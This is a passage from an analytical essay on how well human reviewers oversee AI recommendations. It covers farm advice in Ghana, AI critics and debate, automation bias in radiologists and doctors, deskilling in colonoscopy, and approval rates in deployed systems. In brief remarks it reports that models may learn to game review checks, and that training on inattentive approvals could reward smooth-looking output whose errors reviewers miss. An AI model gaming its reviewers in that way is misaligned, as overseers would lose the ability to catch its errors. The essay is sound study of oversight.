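Another solution is to have someone more knowledgeable check the advice first. *Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in Ghana that gives farmers advice on pesticides. The farmer photographs the crop damage and sends a report by phone. Software looks up which pesticides the rules allow for that crop and growth stage, a language model drafts the advice, and an automated check compares the draft with the rules. A government extension officer then approves or edits the draft before it goes to the farmer.

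Farmers need an app like this. The 30 officers in the pilot each supported almost 1,500 farmers on average. Of 36 farmers surveyed, 24 said that before they had the app, they bought sprays from a local shop without any advice.

During training sessions, officers reviewed 135 AI drafts. They passed 102 unchanged, edited 14 without altering the substance, and made substantive changes to 19. Most of the substantive changes concerned the choice or dose of pesticide. Li and colleagues counted the other 116 drafts as correct, which gives the AI a success rate of 85.9%.

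This calculation assumes that the officers missed nothing. If 19 drafts were wrong and the officers changed those, they caught every error. If 40 were wrong, they caught fewer than half, and the AI's true success rate was about 70%. The published figures would be the same in both cases. To measure what share of errors the officers caught, researchers would need to identify the errors independently of them.

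An error that one officer misses could also reach other farmers, because the system stores approved advice and can reuse it when a new report closely matches an earlier one. In a simulation with 1,240 reports, it answered 60% from this store. Li and colleagues graded the simulated answers with another AI model, after testing how well that model agreed with the officers' decisions on the 135 drafts. That test can't show whether the grader would detect the kinds of error that officers overlook.

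Of the 36 farmers, 34 agreed that knowing an officer had checked their report made them trust the advice more. Li and colleagues conclude that the check is the main reason the farmers trusted the advice, but 33 of the 36 also said they trusted the app's recommendations, and the survey had no comparison group of farmers who got unchecked advice. More importantly, the farmers could not see how carefully an officer had read a draft. Their answers would probably have been similar if the officers had approved everything without looking, and in that case the extra trust would have made the farmers worse off.

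Fourteen of the 30 officers agreed that they had noticed the AI make a mistake or give incorrect advice. The paper describes this as mistakes "in nearly half of the cases", but it is the share of officers who noticed at least one mistake, not the share of cases with mistakes. So some officers were reading closely enough to find errors, though how many they missed is unknown.

### Testing advice on one strip

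Most of the Ghanaian farmers also thought the app had saved most of their crops. They could not really know, because they had not seen what would have happened without it. A farmer can partly solve this problem by treating one strip of a field differently and comparing the harvests.

Testing advice on a small scale first works very well when bad advice does fast, obvious damage. If Wu had first sprayed one of his 150 mu of sesame and waited a day, he would have lost about $140 worth of sesame instead of more than $20,000. He wouldn't have needed to know any chemistry or judge how reliable the chatbot was.

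Smaller effects are harder to see because yields vary between strips of the same field, for reasons such as soil and drainage. Suppose the standard deviation of wheat yields between strips is 0.4 tonnes per hectare. The difference between two strips then has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57 tonnes per hectare. The table shows how often the untreated strips would have a higher average yield even though the treatment works.

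| Pairs of strips | If the treatment adds 0.3 tonnes | If the treatment adds 1 tonne |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 4% |
| 4 | 14% | Under 0.1% |
| 16 | 2% | Under 0.1% |

A farmer who tests a fungicide with a modest benefit on a single strip would reach the wrong conclusion three times in ten. He would need about 28 pairs of treated and untreated strips to have an 80% chance of showing a 0.3-tonne gain at the usual 95% confidence. Collecting that many, over several years or by sharing results with neighbours, would amount to a research project.

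Untreated strips are also a poor way to test protection against rare disasters. If an epidemic comes one year in ten, a farmer has a 59% chance of seeing none in five years. He might then conclude from his strips that the fungicide was useless, when it may have been worth buying as insurance. And if disease breaks out in an untreated strip, it can spread to the rest of the field.

### When the AI knows more than its reviewer

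A reviewer can sometimes do something similar, such as trying new software on a few computers first. This is often impossible, because the decision is a single loan or diagnosis, or because the harm would take years to appear. If the AI also knows more than the reviewer, its recommendation is a credence good. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems "scalable oversight".

When people cannot check the substance of advice, they judge it by appearances. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Some experienced software developers also use shortcuts, such as treating an AI agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

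A second AI model can help by pointing to a specific flaw that a reviewer could not have found himself but can recognise once he sees it. Suppose a reviewer who knows nothing about herbicides receives Wu's spraying plan. It looks thorough, and he doesn't know where to start checking it. If another model then points out that fomesafen kills broadleaf plants and that sesame is one, he can confirm both facts in a few minutes.

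*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) suggests two reasons why a critique may be easier for people to judge than the original answer. The critique directs their attention to general principles instead of many details, and it lets them compare two positions, which is often easier than judging one alone.

### What AI critics find and what they invent

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes models that OpenAI trained to criticise AI-written code. These models caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless".

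But the critics also reported bugs that did not exist. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites the finding that people working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, so the human reviewers helped.

False alarms remain a problem with newer models. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested language models as reviewers of chip designs and found that they rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct designs. Asking a model to give its reasoning before its verdict improved the results more than any other change. The paper advises engineers to verify a model's explanations, especially if the model rejects many designs.

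The human still has to check which of a critic's flags are right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a critic flags 90 of them along with 270 correct ones. Three out of four flags are false alarms. A reviewer who rejects everything the critic flags catches 90% of the errors but also rejects 30% of the good outputs. If he instead examines each flagged output and judges it correctly 80% of the time, he catches 72% of the errors and rejects only 6% of the good outputs. He also examines only 360 outputs instead of 1,000, and knows what to look for in each.

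This works only if he can judge the flags. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised AI reviewers for examining a paper's computer code and finding discrepancies. One, commenting on a problem that no reviewer could have found from the manuscript alone, added "if true". An expert who has to add "if true" knows where to look but can't tell whether the error is real without running the code or asking someone who can.

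Companies already use AI critics widely. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz reports that OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every code change its staff propose internally, and that 80% of developers' reactions are positive. As with the farmers in Ghana, users' approval is weak evidence of how many errors the check misses. Trębacz also warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much, which is a new risk, and that models may learn to game the checks. A developer who knows that an AI will review his code may read it less carefully himself, so that the AI's review partly replaces his own.

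### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them. Researchers hope that debaters will find it easier to expose a false claim than to defend one. Experiments usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that is assigned one of the two answers at random, so it argues for the wrong answer about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims about the disease were true and gave their confidence, then questioned the AI over three rounds and answered again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 sessions with debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in the 448 sessions with a single adviser.

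The sessions in which a single adviser contradicted the judge show what went wrong.

| Judge's first answer | Adviser's position | Sessions | Judges who switched to the adviser's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 50.7% |

Good advice persuaded people more often than bad advice did, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But half of those who started with the right answer let the adviser talk them out of it. Debate protected people with mainstream views particularly well. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

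Debate also made people's confidence more accurate, but not by enough to be very useful. The Brier score averages the squared gap between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome, so lower is better. It was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after a single adviser. Someone who always said "50%" would score 0.25.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

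The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks. Each question had two possible answers, so people who started at 41.3% accuracy were doing worse than if they had guessed. Anything that made them abandon their first beliefs and guess would have raised their accuracy to about 50%, which leaves an improvement of less than eight percentage points. Even after a debate, more than four in ten judges chose the wrong answer, an error rate far too high for a reviewer with the final say on anything important.

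Carro and colleagues combined people's judgments by weighting each person's vote by confidence, which raised the accuracy of groups from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not help. Across the debate and discussion experiments, 61.3% of judgments were right, compared with 75% of the roughly 28% that people made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. An organisation could therefore accept the confident judgments and send the rest to someone else, although a quarter of the confident ones would still be wrong.

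Debate worked less reliably when a weaker AI model replaced the human judge. It significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%, but did not help most of the other models, and some became less accurate.

Debate doesn't always help people either. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, tested a simple form of it. Participants saw one AI analysis arguing that a sentence was accurate and another arguing that it was not. They did no better than people without help, and may have ignored both analyses.

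The difference may be due to what the debaters knew. Jain and colleagues gave people only cases in which the AI had low confidence. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people working without it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) cites earlier work in which debate between models not trained to debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. If that is generally true, debate is most promising when the AI knows more than its reviewer, and is a poor use of time when the reviewer knows more. Participants in the DeepMind study also read only a single exchange and could not question the debaters, whereas Rahman and colleagues' judges could.

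### Which kinds of help lead people to rely too much

Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of AI help with no help at all. Participants decided whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. The AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of this output.

On the cases where the AI was unsure, only showing people the search results and selected quotations, without reasoning or a verdict, clearly improved overall accuracy. People given this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. Their accuracy was 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was right, compared with 71.3% without help, and they did no worse than people without help when the verdict was wrong.

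When people also saw the reasoning and the verdict, their accuracy rose to 86% where the AI was right but fell significantly below that of unaided people where it was wrong, even though they had read several warnings that the information could be misleading. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Unlike the quotations, which participants could judge for themselves, the verdict gave them an answer to copy.

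By a later round, the pool of participants had improved at fact-checking, raising their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer made a clear difference, and seeing the full analysis with its verdict and confidence score made people less accurate than having no help. A company that tested its review screen on new staff could therefore end up with one that makes experienced staff less accurate.

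Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a different kind of help on questions about science, long documents and deception, among other subjects. When GPT-5-mini was unsure of an answer, people saw its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy on these questions rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's preferred answer was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when that answer was wrong. Most of the gain came from people agreeing with the AI when it was right, and an organisation can get that benefit without a reviewer by using the AI's answer.

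The same study shows that reviewers may be able to add little to an AI's accuracy. Across all questions, the AI alone was right 68.9% of the time. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect choices between the two answers would have been right just under 78% of the time. When the researchers used confidence scores to choose, they were right 69.3% of the time. The AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions needed a human.

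### Testing a recommendation that has no right answer

These experiments all used questions with known answers. A manager who asks an AI which of two suppliers to choose may never learn which was better. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing how well such a recommendation holds up when the question changes. Their method applies four tests in order:

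- The user asks the identical question several times.
- The user changes the wording or the order of the options without changing the decision.
- The user adds realistic details, such as a tight deadline.
- The user asks about broader or related situations.

A recommendation that fails either of the first two tests has no support, because it depends on chance or on phrasing. One that passes both but changes when the user adds details has conditional support, so the user should find out which details apply before acting. For six of the seven models that Vardi and Sedoc examined, recommendations that passed more of the tests also tended to be ones that people independently agreed on.

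This is an easy way to find some unreliable advice, and a farmer could do much of it by asking a chatbot the same question again on another day. But a model can be consistently wrong. If a chatbot always recommended fomesafen over hand weeding, whatever the crop, it would give the same answer for sesame every time, however the farmer phrased the question. It would also give that answer for soybeans, and the recommendation could do better on the fourth test as a result, even though the failure to distinguish between the two crops would kill the sesame.

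## How checking turns into routine approval

People also accept wrong advice that they are trained to check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the product. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

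| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the images, yet even the most experienced gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't predict how many errors radiologists miss at work, because the researchers made up the suggestions and a hospital would probably not keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time.

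Automation bias means relying too much on automated output and discounting evidence against it. Complacency means failing to look for such evidence because the system usually works. A radiologist shows automation bias if she sees a suspicious shadow but accepts the software's rating of the scan as normal, and complacency if she barely looks at the image. In both cases she approves the same wrong rating, so the hospital's records won't show which problem she needs help with.

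### Ability and threshold

Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a reviewer might miss an error. He may have little ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, which the *d′* score described earlier measures. Or he may have a high threshold, meaning that he must be very suspicious before he objects. The usual measure of the threshold is

*c* = −½ [*z*(catch rate) + *z*(false rejection rate)].

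When the number is zero, the proportion of wrong recommendations the reviewer accepts equals the proportion of right ones he rejects. The higher the number, the more evidence of an error he needs before he objects. The table shows a reviewer with a constant *d′* of 2 who handles 1,000 recommendations, 100 of which are wrong.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected |
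|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 16 | 143 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.1% | 84 | 1 |

A reviewer who drifts from the first row to the last is as skilled as before. He could still pick out the more suspicious recommendations if asked, but he now lets most of them through, so teaching him to recognise errors would do little to help.

### When errors become rare

A reviewer has good reason to raise his threshold as errors become rarer. If 99 recommendations in 100 are right, a mild suspicion is nearly always a false alarm. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, and suppose that missing an error does *k* times as much harm as rejecting a right recommendation. The threshold that does the least harm overall is then

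*c* = ln[(1 − *e*) / (*k* × *e*)] / *d′*.

For a reviewer with a *d′* of 2, this gives the following catch rates.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Best catch rate if both mistakes are equally harmful | Best catch rate if a missed error is 20 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 58% |

When only 1% of the advice is wrong, and missing an error is as harmful as rejecting good advice, a sensible reviewer lets nine in ten errors through. Whether he should depends on how much harm a missed error does, and he may not feel that harm himself. If a needless rejection means an afternoon of paperwork for him, while a missed error harms a patient he will never meet, he will tend to approve advice more readily than is good for the patient.

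People find an AI tool more attractive when they see it fail less often. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants watched an AI tool attempt to draw diagrams and then bid for the chance to use it. They bid $0.27 on average after seeing one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. The bids don't measure whether participants would check the tool's output.

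When errors are rare, a reviewer also gets little practice at catching them. Suppose he handles 50 recommendations a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. He sees an error about once every four working weeks. If he catches half of them, he catches one about every eight weeks, and unless someone tells him about the errors he missed, he will think the system makes half as many as it does.

### When attention drifts and caseloads grow

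In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automated system does by itself, the less its operators know about the current situation and the less prepared they are to step in. But they have to step in mainly in unusual situations, when they must understand a great deal quickly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this idea to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions with little human direction.

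Agents make this worse by producing plans, messages and file changes faster than anyone can read them. The paper cites accounts of "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. Much of this evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from software developers' self-reports, so it is a poor guide to how fast attention fades or how many errors get through as a result.

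Some people may never have checked at all. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some checked every answer and others checked none. Prior trust in chatbots predicted checking better than anything about the answer did. Participants earned only £0.10 a question, which gave them little reason to spend five minutes on one. But if reviewers at work behave the same way, whether an error is caught depends largely on who reviews it.

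Growing caseloads can have the same effect on a conscientious reviewer. Suppose a proper check takes eight minutes, so he can do 60 in an eight-hour day. His employer introduces an AI system to save time and gives him 240 cases a day. He can check a quarter of them properly and approve the rest unchecked, but then he will catch at most about a quarter of the errors unless he can guess which cases contain them. Or he can spend two minutes on each case, which may be enough to spot a missing signature but not a wrong diagnosis.

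### When the recommendation comes first

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested whether recommendations change the evidence people require. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words, some chosen to mislead, and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group worked without help. Three groups saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time, alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. Everyone did ten rounds with feedback and then ten without.

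The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in their ability to tell whether the theme was present. But all three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to say it was present. Their thresholds were lower than the unaided group's by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, 0.34 with an added explanation and 0.21 with added exploration tools. The group that explored without a recommendation did not differ clearly from the unaided group. It took the longest, at 48.5 seconds a decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for the group that saw only a recommendation.

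If people's *d′* were 1, then at the model's baseline threshold of 1.16 they would find 25% of the real themes and wrongly report 5% of the absent ones. Lowering the threshold by 0.34 would raise these figures to 37% and 9%. If the task were matching suspects to evidence, investigators would identify more of the guilty and accuse nearly twice as many of the innocent. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this change.

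However, Benk and Miller measured people's threshold for saying that a theme was present, not for objecting to the AI system, so their result doesn't show that people let more wrong recommendations through. The unaided group was very reluctant to say a theme was present, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral, which might be an improvement in some jobs. Benk and Miller add that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but they base this on lay participants with different levels of knowledge about the task. It would be a mistake to apply the claim to forensic analysts without testing some.

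A study of skin diagnosis, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, gives more direct evidence on whether it matters when people see the AI's answer. Nearly 800 people took part, from members of the public to primary care physicians. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's own account of the study, people deferred more to the AI system when they saw its answer before forming their own view. Even physicians did this, and the effect was particularly strong when the answer came with a written explanation.

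### When correcting takes more work than accepting

An office that asks reviewers to justify rejections but not approvals makes approval the easier choice. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of a small burden of this kind on 2,784 people recruited online. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement written by the researchers, such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct. Half the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to find and enter the right one.

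Beck and colleagues also randomly varied whether the first three statements were all correct or all wrong, and offered a random half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%. They judged everyone on the last seven tables, four of which had wrong statements.

People who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections than people who only had to object. They missed more errors but also "corrected" fewer statements that were already right. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group, and this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. So the extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them worse at the task. Beck and colleagues stress the missed errors, which is reasonable if those do the most damage. Where most recommendations are right and needless corrections are harmful,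 the extra work might help.

The other results count against some popular explanations. Seeing three correct or three wrong statements at the start did not meaningfully change what people did later, so a short run of good advice does not always make people less careful. The bonus didn't help, but participants had only a one-in-ten chance of winning it, so it was worth about 7.5 pence to a typical participant.

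How often people caught an error depended heavily on what they had to know to spot it. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke one of the reporting rules explained on the screen. Trying harder might not have helped people who didn't understand the rule.

Participants who disliked AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they missed fewer errors. This doesn't necessarily make sceptics better reviewers. Four of the seven statements were wrong, which gave suspicious participants an advantage. If one statement in 20 had been wrong, people who objected more readily would have had far fewer errors to catch and would have been more likely to wrongly object to correct statements.

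Accepting a flawed output can also be a deliberate choice. In *OmniScribble* (2026), eight people made animated sketches with an AI system that proposed how things should move. They accepted most proposals immediately, but five of them intervened at least once, when a correction seemed worth the effort. In several cases they let small flaws pass because they expected a later stage of the software to fix them. That is harmless in a cartoon, but a loan officer who assumes that a colleague will look at the file again could be making a serious mistake, particularly if the colleague assumes that the officer has already checked it.

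### Doctors who saw wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 participating doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how to use AI and evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot.

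Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors who received some recommendations with planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. Only three of those cases had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the difference on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

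The researchers conclude that wrong advice degrades doctors' performance through automation bias. But the comparison group also had AI recommendations, and theirs were correct. Part of the 14-point difference may therefore come from correct advice helping that group, rather than wrong advice harming the other. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not meet the high bar of making doctors as accurate with flawed advice as with good advice.

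In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, each before seeing any advice on it. They then saw an answer and sources from a language model called CORA, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

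The sources had a strong influence on when doctors changed their minds.

| | Doctor judged that a source supported CORA | Doctor judged that no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor switched | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor held firm | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support CORA's answer, doctors switched to it 77% of the time if it was right and 65% of the time if it was wrong. Without such support, the figures were 34% and 8%, so doctors were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A supporting source made doctors more willing to switch, and it also seems to have replaced their own judgment of the answer.

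The numbers are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign the support at random, so a doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its sources generously. Most of the answers that doctors considered supported were right, so following a source was a good policy on average.

Other studies found doctors harder to mislead. In the skin-diagnosis study, wrong advice with a fluent explanation reduced the public's accuracy by about 21%, while the physicians' accuracy held steady. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. But in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting these less than the correct ones. They may have had doubts that weren't strong enough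 to make them object.

Real consultations may also differ from written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some specialists had a chatbot's assessment of the patient. To look for signs of copying, the researchers compared these specialists' notes with those of doctors without the chatbot, and could hardly tell them apart. This is reassuring, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot usually reached the conclusion the doctor would have reached anyway. The comparison doesn't show what the specialists would have done with a wrong assessment.

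### Whether skill fades

A reviewer who no longer does a task may eventually lose the ability to judge it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using AI software in late 2021 to point out adenomas. Doctors then used the software in only some examinations, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done in the three months after.

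According to Zhou's (2025) summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the change and in 22.4% of 648 after it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If the detection rate of such experienced doctors fell by a fifth within three months, reviewers in other fields would have reason to worry.

Zhou, who is a gastroenterologist, gives several reasons for caution:

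- The patients in the two periods differed in sex and in how many had sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not adjust for ones they hadn't measured.
- It is unclear whether chance alone decided which patients had an examination without AI after the change. If doctors tended to use the software on patients they thought likelier to have growths, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find.
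- The researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

Even if the decline was real, the doctors may have been looking less carefully rather than losing skill. They had an average of 28 years' experience, and it seems unlikely that they forgot within a few months what an adenoma looks like. Zhou cites a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. A doctor who got used to waiting for the software to mark a growth might keep the habit when it was off. If so, the remedy would be to restore attention, which is probably easier than rebuilding expertise.

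A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI software, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
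|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their rate of finding polyps looks higher afterwards than before, but some of the doctors who found fewer polyps did few examinations in the last phase. When the researchers adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before, so there was no clear sign that these doctors had lost skill or learned much from the software. For experienced doctors, the odds afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish study's estimate of 0.69 is outside that range.

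The two studies do not quite contradict each other, because they counted different growths and the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether. Doctors who switch back and forth might keep a habit of waiting for the software that they would lose if they knew it was gone. But the Norwegian result makes rapid, lasting loss of skill less likely. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that more research was needed to confirm the Polish finding.

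### What approvals show in systems already in use

Outside experiments, organisations usually know how often reviewers changed a recommendation but not how often they should have.

Polish job centres once used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but very rarely did. They may have been approving the software's choices without checking them, or the software may have sorted people well. Nobody independently established which profile each person should have had. Clerks also entered the answers the software used, so a clerk who thought someone needed more help could have influenced the profile by recording those answers differently. The records would then show that the clerk agreed with the software.

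Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will suffer it again. Officers answer questions about the case, and the software calculates a risk level that helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but usually don't. It is hard to tell from later attacks whether the ratings were wrong, because a few women rated low-risk will be attacked even if the ratings are accurate, and a woman rated high-risk may avoid attack because the protection worked. A fairer test would be to give experienced officers a sample of old cases without the software's rating and see how often they disagreed with it.

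In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had signed off on denials of claims in batches, without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed the report's account of its process. If the report is right, the doctors were rubber-stamping the denials even if most were correct, because a doctor who doesn't open a file can't find anything in it that would change the decision. Any correct denials would be due to the software, and the doctors' signatures would only make them look like medical judgments.

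Anthropic has published figures showing that users of its coding agent approve the great majority of the agent's permission requests. A high approval rate is expected, since the user has asked for the work and most steps are harmless. If two requests in 1,000 would do damage, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of all requests, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Even a lower rate would be weak evidence of safety, because users may refuse requests that are merely unhelpful and still approve the dangerous ones.

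### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who supervise an agent must follow a long plan, judge each step as an expert would and keep their own goal in mind, and they soon fall back on shortcuts. The agent also does the work that used to keep their skills sharp. The paper says beginners who rely on an agent may never learn enough to supervise it.

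One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that people evaluate the results a search engine gives them, whereas they must authorise an agent's actions while it works. It adds that agents are changing too fast for people to get used to them. The first reply is persuasive about the amount of work involved. The second is weaker, because agents that change quickly may also become easier to supervise or make fewer mistakes.

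The argument combines two claims that need different evidence. Approving requests all day very plausibly makes people less attentive, and a rested reviewer might recover by the next morning. The claim that people lose the underlying ability over months or years has much less support. The paper has no new data, and some of the research it cites studied people who used AI to do a task rather than people who supervised it. For example, it cites reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but we can't infer from that how many errors a supervisor would miss. The Norwegian colonoscopy results are some evidence against a general decline, although those doctors kept examining patients themselves, so they got far more practice than someone who only approves an agent's work.

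The paper also describes how oversight could get worse even if reviewers stay just as skilled and attentive. Developers often train AI systems on people's approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward smooth explanations and simplified plans along with good work. Errors that reviewers notice would become rarer, while the ones they overlook would remain. A reviewer's catch rate could then fall over the years, because more and more of the errors reaching him would be ones he had never been able to see.

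## When a reviewer's overrides improve the decision

An override improves a decision when it replaces a wrong recommendation with a right one. Most recommendations from a good system are already right, so its reviewer has many more chances to introduce an error than to correct one. Even a reviewer who corrects half the system's errors can therefore add more errors than they remove, by overriding recommendations that were right.

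### Counting the errors that review removes and adds

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *s* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate. Let *r* be the chance that the replacement for wrong advice is right, and *w* the chance that the replacement for right advice is wrong. (A farmer who rightly rejects one herbicide may choose another that also kills his crop, and a farmer who needlessly rejects a good one may choose another that works just as well.) Review lowers the number of errors only if

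*e* × *s* × *r* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *w*.

The left side is the share of cases in which review removes an error, and the right side is the share in which it adds one. The table is for a reviewer who catches half of the wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of the right ones, with *r* and *w* both equal to 0.8.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors per 1,000 cases without review | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors per 1,000 cases with review |
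|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 36 | 96 |
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 38 | 68 |
| 2% | 20 | 8 | 39 | 51 |

The reviewer is equally good in every row. He goes from slightly useful to harmful because the system improves, and this happens when about 9% of the system's recommendations are wrong.

This assumes that the reviewer keeps rejecting 5% of the good advice instead of raising his threshold for overriding as errors become rarer. But when 2% of the advice is wrong, even with the best threshold for someone of his ability, he would remove only about one error per 1,000 cases and add about one per 2,000. His overrides would no longer do harm on balance, but the benefit would hardly justify employing him.

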